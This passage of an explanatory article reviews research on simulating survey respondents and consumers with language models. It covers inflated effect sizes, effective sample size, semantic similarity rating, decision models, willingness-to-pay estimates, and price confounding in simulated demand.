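*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024), which Hullman and colleagues cite, tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 on 156 experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for 68 to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

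Suppose a company tests 100 changes to its packaging, of which 50 would have a significant effect on people. In the most favorable combination of the published rates, the simulation gives significant results for about 41 of the 50 that work and 34 of the 50 that don't. If the company picks from the changes with significant results, its chance of picking one that works rises from 50 to 54 percent. In the least favorable combination, it falls to 47 percent.

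Cui and colleagues point out that the simulated data may have less noise and therefore narrower confidence intervals. Some of the human experiments were surely too small to detect real effects, and a simulation could correctly find those. But less noise helps only if the difference between conditions is accurate, and the simulated effects were generally too large. Cui and colleagues measured them with Fisher's z, a rescaled correlation, and found values about two to three times as large as in people. A human correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a simulated one of between 0.38 and 0.54. If the simulated answers had half the standard deviation of the human ones, that alone would produce roughly the lower figure, even if the model had the difference between conditions exactly right.

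The models did worse on interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, and reproduced only 46 to 63 percent of them. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) reports a larger gap between main effects and interactions in experiments on media effects, with 84 of 111 main effects (76 percent) reproduced but only 27 percent of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so the simulations may not be the only cause of the gap. But a company planning to target its coupons needs to know about interactions, such as whether a coupon works better on families than on single people.

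### Good rankings and inflated effects

Simulated experiments look much more accurate when researchers compare effect sizes and ignore statistical significance. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated with the human effects at 0.85, at least as well as people's forecasts did.

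*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the revised version published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation remained high for studies that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain it. Open-weight models also did well. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that compare many interventions at once, but expert forecasters' correlations were lower there too.

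The predicted effects were still too large, about twice the real ones according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. If every predicted effect were exactly twice the real one, the correlation would be perfect, and a researcher could correct the predictions by halving them.

The factor by which simulations exaggerate effects varies. Park, Zou and colleagues ran five experiments on real people and on simulated versions of them built on Claude Opus 5.5. When the personas contained only demographic facts, the median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large. Adding interviews and survey answers reduced this to 4.9. The correlation between simulated and human effects was still above 0.9, but with only five experiments, the 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. The inflation factors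 are also uncertain, because one of the human effects was only 0.04, and a small error in a divisor that small can change the ratio greatly.

A company could reasonably simulate twenty advertisements, take the five with the largest effects and test those on people. It should not use the simulated p-values to decide which advertisements work, or the simulated effects to forecast sales.

### A thousand draws are not a thousand people

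A researcher who asks 100 personas the same question ten times has 1,000 answers but has learned about only 100 descriptions. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would estimate the average as precisely:

effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here n is the total number of answers, m is the number of draws per persona, and r is the correlation between two answers from the same persona, which equals the share of the variance between personas.

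| Correlation r | 10 draws each (1,000 answers) | 100 draws each (10,000 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 357 | 481 |
| 0.5 | 182 | 198 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 111 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

At temperature 0, r is 1 as long as the personas' answers differ at all, so asking the same persona again adds no information. At an r of 0.9, collecting 9,000 more answers adds the equivalent of one independent answer, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of personas divided by r, which is 111 in this case.

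Researchers have measured correlations in classification tasks, where high values are common. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, which meant that ten ratings of an item contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Treating the ten as independent typically understated the standard error by a factor of almost three. Using different models does not eliminate the problem. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), judgments from five different models contained as much information as about 1.6 independent judgments.

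A low r does not show that the personas affect a model's answers. If the model draws every answer from the same distribution regardless of persona, r is zero and the formula gives an effective sample size of 1,000. The resulting estimate is very precise, but it only describes how the model answers when the persona makes no difference.

The formula also accounts only for random error around the model's own average. Suppose people would pay $22 on average and the model's answers average $20 with a standard deviation of $2. With 1,000 independent answers, the 95 percent confidence interval is $20 plus or minus 12 cents. Using an effective sample size of 110 widens it to plus or minus 37 cents, which still excludes $22. Drawing more answers would not remove the $2 error, because all the answers share it.

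Some researchers therefore measure how many real people a simulation is worth. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) limits the number of simulated answers so that the confidence interval stays wide enough to be reliable, and treats that limit as a measure of the model's quality for yes-or-no questions. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) uses mean squared error instead. In the lunch-box example, people's WTP has a standard deviation of $8, so the average of 16 people has a standard error of $2, which equals the model's bias. The simulation is therefore worth at most about 16 people on this question, however many answers the company generates.

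Larger simulated samples also fail to reproduce the variety of real respondents. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests how well simulated respondents cover the combinations of answers that real people give across a survey. No model matched a human sample, and all of them did worse than a Gaussian copula at every sample size and temperature tested. A Gaussian copula is a simple statistical method that generates answers from the distribution of human answers to each question and the correlations between questions. It needs human data, which a company may not have, but its better results show that the problem isn't simply a shortage of simulated respondents.

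### Checks before any test

Researchers can catch most of these problems with a few calculations before they run a test:

- Count the distinct answers in each condition, after rounding. With a single answer overall there is nothing to test. If there are only two or three prices, it is safer to analyze them as categories.
- Find the share of answers on the most common value. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu gave up on a question at 99 percent and admit that this limit is arbitrary. It is also lenient, since a question with only four exceptions among 300 answers would pass.
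- Calculate the SD ratio separately for each condition. If every persona offers $20 for the plain lid and $28 for the leakproof one, the pooled standard deviation is a respectable $4, but there is no variation within either condition.
- Tabulate the answers against each condition and persona trait, and look for cells that are empty or nearly so. A common rule of thumb for logistic regression is ten cases of the rarer answer per coefficient. A regression with 11 persona items would then need about 110 refusals.
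- Ask each persona several times and compare the variation within personas with the variation between them. If nearly all of it is within personas, a regression on persona traits has little to find. If nearly all of it is between them, further draws are a waste of money.

The SD ratio requires human data, but 50 people are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 20 percent if answers roughly follow a bell curve. When the ratio is low, the researcher can calculate the t statistic using the human standard deviation and the number of people a real study would have. For the lunch-box lids, this brings t back down from 5.00 to 1.25. It doesn't correct an error in the estimated difference between the lids.

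### When no inference is possible

If all or nearly all the answers are the same, the researcher should report that the simulation cannot support a test, not that it found no effect. Saynova and colleagues tested whether models could identify experiments that fail when repeated with people. When the answers varied too little to calculate an effect, they counted the result as a failed replication. Five of the 14 experiments had failed with people, so a model that always gave the same answer would have identified all five correctly without predicting anything.

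When simulated answers vary too little, Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers limit themselves to broad group-level patterns. Raising the temperature until the regression runs does not solve the problem, because the temperature then determines the standard errors.

The average or purchase share can still be a useful prediction without a margin of error. For example, the four models that always bought noodles came within five percentage points of the human purchase rate. If all 300 simulated respondents buy the lunch box at $24, the company can report a predicted purchase share of 100 percent and compare it with sales, but it should say that the simulation provides no estimate of how income affects buying.

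## Ways of asking that restore the spread of answers

Most of the clustered answers described so far came from asking a model for one number or one choice at a time. Kuric and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 could describe far more variety than it produced when answering as one persona, so the model may still be able to produce some of the missing spread. Researchers have tried to recover it by having the model write a sentence or give probabilities, and by changing the prompt, the persona or the model's training.

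### From a sentence to a rating

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Benjamin Maier and colleagues, October 2025) describes a method called semantic similarity rating. Researchers give the model a persona and a picture of a product idea, and ask how likely it is to buy the product. The model writes a short reaction instead of choosing a number from 1 to 5. For the lunch box, it might write "I'd probably get it for work, though $24 is a bit steep."

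A second model then produces an embedding of the reaction, which is a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers also have embeddings for five anchor sentences, one for each point on the scale, ranging from a purchase being unlikely to a purchase being likely. They measure how similar the reaction is to each anchor and turn the similarities into probabilities:

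probability of rating r = (similarity to anchor r − lowest similarity) ÷ (sum of these differences over the five anchors)

Suppose a reaction's similarities to anchors 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.39. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09, which add up to 0.30. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0 percent for a 1, 10 percent for a 2, 20 percent for a 3, 40 percent for a 4 and 30 percent for a 5. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be almost equal, because even opposite statements about buying have similar embeddings. In the main results, Maier and colleagues averaged the probabilities from six different sets of anchors.

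Seven of the nine authors work for PyMC Labs, a statistical consultancy, and two for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal care products. Both employers have a stake in whether such products can be tested cheaply this way.

The human data came from 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. Each survey covered one product idea. Maier and colleagues simulated these people with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using each person's known demographics. They compared their method with asking the model for a rating directly, and with having the same model rate the sentence it had written.

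| | Similarity to human distribution | Correlation across products, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct rating | 0.26 | 82% |
| GPT-4o, rates its own sentence | 0.72 | 85% |
| GPT-4o, semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% |
| Gemini, direct rating | 0.39 | 80% |
| Gemini, rates its own sentence | 0.59 | 92% |
| Gemini, semantic similarity | 0.80 | 91% |

The similarity score is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two distributions, so identical distributions score 1. Direct ratings scored badly because they clustered on 3, as described earlier. The last column shows how well the simulated product averages followed the human ones. Its ceiling is the correlation between two random halves of each survey's respondents, used as a substitute for surveying people twice.

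The distribution of answers improves greatly for both models, but the evidence that embeddings also help to rank products is weaker. Gemini ranked products about as well when it rated its own sentences instead of using embeddings, so the improvement over direct ratings could come from writing a sentence first. When GPT-4o received a written description of each product instead of a picture, its direct ratings reached 90 percent of the ceiling, compared with 82 percent for semantic similarity.

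Reaching 90 percent is also less impressive than it seems, because sampling error in both halves of the human sample lowers the correlation between them. A simulation that gave the true average for every product would have no such error and could score above 100 percent.

The simulated averages differed too much between products, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for people (the paper gives both figures). Maier and colleagues think the range is wider because simulated consumers are less inclined than people to answer positively, and suggest this could help companies tell good ideas from bad ones. The wider range could equally be the exaggeration of effects that other simulations show. Either way, a company could use the ranking of products but not the size of the differences.

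They also adjusted the anchor sentences by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and say it is unclear how well the anchors would work on others. When they asked Gemini how relevant each product was, with new anchors for that question, the similarity score was 0.81 and the correlation reached 82 percent of the ceiling. This used the same surveys and people, so it is only a partial test on new material.

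### The right spread without the right ranking

One test left out the personas, so Gemini saw the product pictures but received no information about who was answering. The similarity score rose to 0.91, and the average rating was close to the human 4.0. But the correlation across products fell to 50 percent of the ceiling with the best of the six anchor sets, compared with 92 percent when the prompts included personas. With the probabilities averaged over all six sets, as in the main results, it fell to 15.5 percent. A company that checked only the distribution would therefore have chosen the version without personas, even though its ratings reflected the differences between products less accurately.

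Maier and colleagues suggest that a model without a persona rates everything favorably and makes too little use of the product information, which would explain the poor ranking. The similarity score was high because people's answers barely differed between products, so any fixed distribution with mostly 4s and 5s would fit all 57 surveys fairly well. A marginal baseline would probably have scored about as well, but the researchers don't report one.

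Some of the spread also comes from the conversion. If all 300 lunch-box personas wrote the same sentence, the formula would still give the 10, 20, 40 and 30 percent shares calculated above, which have a standard deviation of 0.94. As with a higher temperature, the distribution can look realistic without showing which people are more likely to buy.

With personas, at least some of the variation reflected differences between real respondents. Simulated people with money problems were less likely to buy, as in the real surveys, and GPT-4o reproduced the lower interest among the youngest and oldest respondents. The simulations were less successful at reproducing differences by gender and region, although neither made much difference to people's answers.

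The researchers also trained a conventional machine-learning model on half of the surveys, using respondents' demographics and each product's category, price tier and source. On the other half, it reached 65 percent of the ceiling, compared with 88 percent for the semantic-similarity method using GPT-4o. This is good evidence that GPT-4o drew useful information from the product descriptions, though the hand-adjusted anchors give it some advantage.

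### Anchor wording and simulated reasons

Because the anchors define the scale, their wording can change the results a lot. In *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, Vera Pichardo (2026) tested this on short texts with known ratings. With formal anchors such as "I am very dissatisfied", the best settings gave the right rating for 9 of 17 texts. With anchors that sounded like real customers describing frustration or delight, the best settings got 14 right, an improvement of five texts, or 29 percentage points.

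On a larger set of 69 texts, the method was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it read the text and chose a number. The method's accuracy ranged from 9 of 10 texts about satisfaction to 3 of 9 about importance. For purchase intent, which Maier and colleagues designed the method to measure, it was right on 7 of 8 texts.

These tests measure whether the method finds the single right rating, while its main purpose is to produce a distribution. They still raise the concern that some of the spread in that distribution comes from the method's errors rather than from differences between consumers. In a further experiment with 345 texts, the errors of semantic similarity rating had a variance of 0.87, compared with 0.21 for a language model's ratings. Vera Pichardo treats the smaller figure as a sign that language models compress their ratings, but larger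 errors also widen a distribution.

The written reactions are part of the method's appeal. Maier and colleagues found them much more detailed than the comments real respondents left, and suggested that companies could search them for objections and selling points. In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, Pandey and Jajoo (2026) tested whether simulated reasons match real ones. They asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreen ideas and explain each rating. They then sorted the explanations into seven topics, such as price, safety and suitability for Indian skin, and recorded whether each topic counted for or against buying.

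The women's real reasons helped predict their ratings, reducing the average error on the five-point scale from 0.86 to 0.63. That is unsurprising, since the women wrote them after choosing a rating. Simulated reasons often made the predictions worse. In a test on 30 difficult cases, a model from the GPT-5 family predicted the reasons from facts about each woman and the sunscreen. The error was 2.28 with these predicted reasons and 1.76 with no reasons.

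The usual mistake was to repeat the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her skin, but a simulated reason in such a case might present the natural ingredients as a benefit, because the product description does. The study covers one product category and few people, and its hard cases overstate the average error. Still, detailed comments from simulated consumers are weak evidence of what real customers would object to.

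Pandey and Jajoo also tried to restore strong opinions by simulating each woman three times, as a skeptic, a balanced respondent and an enthusiast. They used semantic similarity to convert the reactions into probabilities, then averaged them. Predictions were much better when they instead used the real answer to pick the best of the three versions for each case. But when they trained a program to pick the version from information available beforehand, it did little better than averaging, which suggests that it is hard to know in advance which customers are skeptical.

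### Models that return probabilities

A more direct method is to have the model return a distribution. Since September 2026, several companies have offered decision models, which are language models adapted to choose among fixed options. They read a description of a situation, a question and the options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text. For the nurse and the $24 lunch box, a decision model might return 62 percent for Yes and 38 percent for No. It can also assign probabilities to the points on an ordered scale.

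A decision model gives probabilities for exactly the options in the question, in one pass through the network, whereas a chat model's next-token probabilities also cover other tokens. The decision model's probabilities estimate how likely each option is, which may differ from the share of people who would choose it.

*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight chat models in November 2026. Its main results concern the four decision models that scored highest on a general benchmark: Jev, D1 Ultra, Mammoth and one from Perplexity. The chat models included GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5.

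The test closest to consumer research used two questions from a household survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. People said what they would do if their income next year were 10 percent higher or lower than expected, choosing from seven answers such as spending some and saving some. The researchers used facts such as age, education, marital status and income bracket to simulate 1,000 of these households.

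The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a model's distribution of answers is from people's. It is 0 for identical distributions and grows quickly when a model gives almost no probability to answers that people often choose. The four decision models scored between about 0.24 and 0.43, while giving all seven answers equal probability scored 0.66. Most of the chat models scored between 1.22 and 2.47, but the two best, Gemini 4 Argon and GLM 5.3 Flash, scored about 0.55.

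The comparison favors decision models in one respect, because the researchers averaged the full probabilities from those models but took one answer per household from the chat models instead of asking them for probabilities. In Ziaei's study, asking GPT-4o for probabilities restored the spread of its answers to one question, so some of the decision models' advantage could come from how the chat models were asked. A fairer test would ask both kinds of model for probabilities.

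In the economic games, participants chose amounts to share, invest or risk, and the researchers grouped the answers into ten ranges. The four decision models were closer to the human distributions than the chat models were in 79 of 80 comparisons by Wasserstein distance. But at best they barely beat a flat guess, which gives every range the same probability. The Perplexity model was closer than the flat guess by at most 2.4 percent of the answer range, and Mammoth by at most 1.3 percent. Jev was further away in both answer formats, by 2.5 and 7.2 percent. Human answers to some of the games were close to flat, so a model could do well by spreading its probability evenly across the ranges.

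### Why chat models won the Turing-style test

Saxena and colleagues also used a test that draws one answer from the model and one from the human data. The model wins if its answer is the more common one among people. In the games, every chat model won more often than any of the four decision models, by 5 to 29 percentage points. On the spending questions, neither type was better overall. The decision models did significantly better in six comparisons and worse in seven, with no clear difference in the other 23.

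This test rewards clustering. Suppose 50 percent of people prefer a steel lunch box, 30 percent a plastic one and 20 percent a cloth one. A model that always answers "steel" wins whenever the human answer is plastic or cloth, which is 50 percent of the time. A perfect simulation, with the same shares as people, wins only 31 percent of the time:

0.5 × (0.3 + 0.2) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.31

The chat models' wins show that they are better at finding common answers in these games, but not that they simulate a population better. Several of them won more often than people did when playing one another.

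A third test used a field experiment in which applicants for a call-center job had chosen between two positions with different wages and working arrangements. The share of applicants choosing the more flexible job rose gradually as its wage increased. The four decision models reproduced this pattern, but the chat models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other. If they responded to prices in the same way, a chat model would predict that nearly all customers stop buying at the same price.

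Decision models are also cheap and fast. Saxena and colleagues estimate that the 18,600 simulated answers needed to repeat the study by Maier and colleagues would take less than ten minutes. They did not repeat it, so there is no direct comparison between decision models and semantic similarity rating on the same products. All the human data also predate the models, whose training data may include some of the results.

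### What the probabilities leave out

*Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) examined whether decision models reproduce the relationships between a person's answers. In the survey it used, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about their performance, engagement and attitudes to change at work. The researchers simulated 100 of these employees with 14 decision models and 47 chat models, using 11 facts about each person, such as age, education and position.

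The average probabilities were close to the human distributions, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.04 to 0.16. But most survey analyses need one answer per person. Rounding each person's expected rating to get that answer raises the divergence to between 0.22 and 0.41, and the answers have only 24 to 59 percent of the human spread. Drawing each answer at random from the probabilities restores the spread but weakens the correlations between questions, by more than half in seven of the models.

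For example, suppose a decision model gives a persona a 60 percent chance of buying the lunch box at $24 and a 70 percent chance at $18. If the software draws the two answers separately, the share of buyers at each price would be right, but about 18 percent of such personas (0.6 × 0.3) would contradict themselves by buying at $24 and refusing at $18. Using the same random number for both draws would prevent this. That works for prices, where the direction is obvious, but not when the researcher wants to discover how the answers to two questions are related.

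Of the 47 chat models, 33 matched the human pattern of correlations better than any decision model whose probabilities the researchers had rounded or reduced to the most likely answer. A chat model writes all its answers in one text, so earlier answers can influence later ones. GPT-6 Luna, which is available in both forms, matched the human pattern much better as a chat model (0.57) than as a decision model (0.34). However, the prompts were not identical, and chat models usually gave answers that were too strongly correlated.

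Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also scored the probabilities as forecasts of each person's own answers. All 14 decision models had errors 6 to 55 percent larger than forecasts based only on the shares of other respondents who gave each answer. Chat models did worse still when the researchers built probabilities from repeated answers. Even a regression trained on real respondents, with the same facts about each person, improved on those shares by only 1 percent. The facts in the personas contained little information about how people would answer, which partly explains the poor forecasts.

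Some errors were unrelated to personas. People's average agreement with the statement "I usually resist new ideas" was 1.86 on a five-point scale, but Microsoft's decision model put it at 3.86. The model seemed to treat many negative statements as if they were positive. A company could catch this mistake by including a question with an obvious answer, such as whether the persona dislikes saving money.

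The audit covers opinions about work, not purchases. Its results are fairly encouraging for a company that only wants decision models to estimate the share of people likely to choose each answer to one question. They give much less support to using the models for a full survey, where the company also wants to know how answers are related, such as whether people who care about the environment also pay more.

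### Prompts that help individuals but hurt the distribution

Changing the prompt is easier than changing the model, but an improvement on one measure can make another worse. In the vaccine study described earlier, Huang and Lee tested six versions of the prompt, which presented the persona either in casual sentences addressed to "you" or as a formal survey record, and placed party identification at the beginning, middle or end. They scored individual predictions with weighted kappa, which here equals Lin's concordance coefficient applied to people's answers instead of regression coefficients.

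The clearest conflict appeared when Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted how much confidence people had in the government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. With party identification last, the formal prompt raised individual agreement by 0.078 but also raised the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution by 0.038, starting from 0.37. The average increase in distance across the three positions of party identification was about the same, and it remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The formal prompt brought the distributions from GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash closer to the human one.

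Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, can rise even when errors grow, because it also depends on how spread out the predictions are. It rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons between prompts, but in eight of those the average squared error rose too. A researcher who chose a prompt by kappa alone could therefore mistake a wider spread for more accurate predictions.

The conflict was an exception, since 15 of the 17 clear changes in the distributions were improvements. When Huang and Lee tested the parts of the formal prompt separately, listing the persona's traits brought the distribution closer to the human one for all three models and both questions. The formal wording caused the harm in Claude's case. Lists also worked better than prose in the noodle and pay-what-you-want studies, so they are a reasonable default.

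Giving income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount in the casual prompt moved GPT-5.4-mini's answers on vaccine safety further from the human distribution and moved Claude's closer to it. Individual agreement hardly changed for either model. Companies that include income in their personas would need to check how they state it separately for each model.

### Richer personas and training on human answers

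Adding relevant past answers to the persona can improve the distribution without changing how the model gives its answer. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* for the insurer AXA, where several of them work. Using a European survey of people aged 50 and over, they gave Qwen 3 14B either seven demographic facts about a person or those facts plus the person's answers to about 175 other survey questions.

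Averaged over 15 questions on topics such as retirement, health and money, the richer personas reduced the total variation distance between the distributions from 0.42 to 0.28. For questions with fixed options, this distance is the share of answers that would have to change to make the two distributions match. The distributions improved clearly on 12 of the questions.

The richer personas still gave too few extreme answers, and they never said "don't know" when asked how much financial risk they would take. Unlike the real respondents, personas with only demographics were almost always right when asked how much €2,000 would grow to after two years at 10 percent interest. Adding past answers to the personas reduced this difference but didn't remove it. A simulated shopper might likewise be too good at comparing prices per kilogram.

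Garzón and colleagues removed only the question they were predicting from the persona, leaving answers to closely related questions, which they acknowledge could have helped the model. A company launching a new kind of product may have no such answers, in which case the improvement should be smaller. More detail doesn't improve every measure. In the digital-twin study by Peng and colleagues, the model predicted individuals' responses with almost the same accuracy from 14 demographic facts as from more than 500 answers.

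Here too, predicting individual answers well is different from matching their distribution. For the question of whether people expected to be working full-time after 63, a conventional model trained on other people's answers had a correlation of 0.44 with individual answers, compared with 0.28 for Qwen with rich personas. But the conventional model's distribution was much further from the human one, at a distance of 0.60 compared with 0.33 for Qwen's.

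Fine-tuning trains a model further on human answers. Garzón and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on a large collection of survey data reduced the gap between simulated and human answers by up to 46 percent, including on surveys the model had not seen. Fine-tuning also made Ziaei's Tulu model more accurate, but its answers became less varied.

A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore test it on people left out of the training data, checking the spread of the model's answers as well as their accuracy. It should also test the model on products left out of the training data, because a model can learn the usual distribution of ratings without learning which new product people will prefer.

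## Simulated demand and willingness to pay compared with human studies

A company setting a price needs to know how many buyers it would lose by charging more. Simulated answers can have a realistic average and spread at one price and still change unrealistically when the price changes, so the effect of price changes needs a separate test.

### Tests from economic theory

Economic theory offers tests that require no human data. Fewer people should buy as the price rises, a high price should put off richer people less, and each person's choices should be consistent.

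In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a language model chose between Pampers and Huggies diapers 1,000 times at each of several prices for Pampers, with Huggies at 30 cents. The model almost always chose Pampers when it was cheaper than Huggies, and Pampers' share generally fell at higher prices, apart from upticks at 35 and 40 cents. The demand curve looks plausible, but the paper uses the model's own choices as the ground truth, so it doesn't test whether parents would respond the same way.

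*What Makes a Sale?* (2026) applies a similar test to a simulated shop. It measures elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls for each 1 percent rise in price. Elasticity was 2.58 for price-sensitive buyers and 0.76 for price-indifferent ones, so a 10 percent price rise would cut demand by about 26 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second. The gap remained significant when the prompts no longer defined the two types of buyer, which suggests that the models had already learned how such buyers are supposed to behave.

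Passing these tests is weak evidence that a language model simulates demand accurately. Models are trained on economics textbooks and discussions of shopping, so they may reproduce the fall in demand as prices rise without getting its size right. A two-line program that buys the lunch box whenever its price is below a limit based on income would pass all three tests, even if its programmer had made up the limits.

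A simulation can get the size of demand badly wrong even when it gets the direction right. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) covers spending on small treats. At 300 yuan, a simulation without survey training predicted 1.197 purchases per person per month, almost four times the 0.317 implied by the answers of 97 real respondents.

A simulation can also show the expected effect of income but exaggerate it. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo choose between laptops as customers with different incomes. The model declined to buy 95 percent of the time when the customer's income was below $50,000 and 34 percent of the time when it was above $150,000. Among real respondents, the rates were 49 and 47 percent. The model was also significantly more likely to choose the product listed first in the prompt, so the study varied the order.

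### Willingness to pay from simulated choices

Brand and colleagues mainly tested whether simulated conjoint studies give the same WTP as human ones. In their first study, from March 2023, the older GPT model text-davinci-003 chose between two toothpastes or bought nothing. The toothpastes differed in brand, price and whether they contained fluoride. The researchers then fitted a logit model, which gives each product a value and turns the values into probabilities:

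value = brand value + a × fluoride + b × price

probability of choosing a product = e^value ÷ (1 + sum of e^value over both products)

Fluoride is 1 if the toothpaste contains it and 0 if it doesn't, and the 1 in the second formula stands for buying nothing. The estimates were 1.647 for a and −0.484 for b, so each extra dollar lowers a toothpaste's value by 0.484. WTP for fluoride is the price increase that exactly cancels its benefit:

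WTP = −a ÷ b = 1.647 ÷ 0.484 = $3.40

An earlier conjoint study of 401 people had found $3.27, and its estimates had also matched market outcomes.

WTP is the ratio of the coefficients a and b, so one effect of clustering doesn't change it. A logit model measures its coefficients relative to the randomness in the choices. If a language model's choices become less random but its trade-offs stay the same, a and b grow by the same factor and their ratio doesn't change. Answers that are too uniform for a significance test can therefore still give the right average WTP, but they can't show how WTP varies between people.

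The close match for fluoride did not extend to deodorant without aluminum, for which the simulated WTP was $0.91 and the human figure was $1.97. The fluoride match also did not hold up well. When Brand and colleagues repeated the toothpaste study on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the simulated WTP for fluoride rose to $4.42. It rose further, to $8.20 and $9.30, in their main studies, which added flavors and let two toothpastes of the same brand compete. New human surveys of about 300 people each gave $2.60 and $2.90, so the changes in design affected the model much more than they affected people.

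The result also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked GPT directly how much more it would pay for fluoride, the median answer was $1.00. They judged conjoint questions to be the better method, but a company with no human data would have little basis for choosing between $1.00 and $9.30.

For laptops, GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of the value of storage and memory were 64 to 90 percent of the human ones. But its answers favored a Microsoft Surface over a MacBook and a 13-inch screen over a 15-inch one, the opposite of people's preferences. For tablets, its estimates of the value of storage, memory and screen size were 70 to 312 percent above the human ones.

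### Fine-tuning on earlier surveys

Companies often have old surveys on similar products. Brand and colleagues tested whether such surveys can improve a model's answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 3,600 human choices from one survey and compared its answers with the human answers from another.

Fine-tuning worked best for new features of a product that the model had trained on. Before fine-tuning, the model gave a positive value to pancake and cucumber toothpaste, which people disliked. After fine-tuning on ordinary flavors, it gave both a negative value. Its estimate for cucumber came within 30 percent of the human one, but its estimate for pancake was −$2.40, compared with about −$7.00 for people. A manufacturer using these estimates would have correctly dropped both flavors.

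The model also valued a built-in laptop projector at about $1,074, roughly three times the human estimate. Fine-tuning it on data about laptops without projectors brought its estimate close to the human one. However, the newer GPT-4o also came close, at about $333, without fine-tuning, so a better model can sometimes replace fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on laptops made the results for tablets worse. The estimates for brand, storage and memory moved further from the human ones, and the model's choices shifted toward smaller screens. Fine-tuning also failed to reproduce differences between customers. In the human data, women would pay $249 more for a MacBook than for a Surface, while men would pay $50 less. The fine-tuned model's estimates were $57 more for women and $45 more for men, even though it was trained on choices labeled with each person's gender and income. A company could reasonably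 use this method to screen new features, but it would still need human respondents to study a new category or divide its market into segments.

### Changing the price changes the situation

Gui and Toubia (2025) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that the usual way of simulating demand has a flaw that better models alone won't remove. Researchers normally send the same prompt several times, changing only the price, and attribute any difference in the answers to the price.

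With real people, this works because the rest of the situation stays the same. A shopper who sees the lunch box at $30 has the same kitchen, memories and nearby shops as she would have had at $18. With a simulated shopper, the model has to fill in everything the prompt leaves out, and the price can affect what it fills in. A price of $30 may suggest a sturdier box or an expensive shop where rival boxes cost $32, while $18 may suggest a clearance sale.

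The two answers then differ for more than one reason. Suppose that raising the price from $18 to $30 would alone lower the purchase share by 40 percentage points. If the model also assumes that the product is better and competing products cost more when the price is $30, and these assumptions add 25 points, the simulated fall is only 15 points. Economists say that the assumptions confound the effect of price.

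Gui and Toubia describe this as a confusion between two questions:

- P(buy | do(price)): how likely is a purchase if someone sets the price at this level?
- P(buy | price): how likely is a purchase in situations where the price happens to be at this level?

A company wants to know how demand would change if only the price changed, but the prompt could also be read as asking how demand differs when other conditions change along with the price. Most of the text about purchases that a model learns from describes ordinary shopping, where prices vary with quality, season and competition, so the model may well answer the second question.

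To check for such assumptions, they gave GPT-4o mini a product's current price and had it fill in missing facts. When the current price was higher, the model gave higher figures for what the shopper paid last time and for a competing product's price, and more days until the product expired. The 2023 version of Gui and Toubia's paper also lists the outside temperature among the facts that can change with the price. GPT-4o mini's answers came from separate prompts, so they show that the model associates these facts with price, but not that the associations determined its purchase decisions.

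### The test on 40 products

Gui and Toubia compared simulated and human demand for 40 popular grocery and household products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice Walmart's regular price. About 1,000 Americans saw one random price for each product and said whether they would buy it. GPT-4o mini answered a similar question 50 times for each combination of product and price.

People bought less as the price rose, but simulated demand rose at first and then fell. This pattern appeared even without the price of zero, which is unusual enough that it could distort a model's answers. If real customers behaved this way, a shop could attract more of them by raising a low price.

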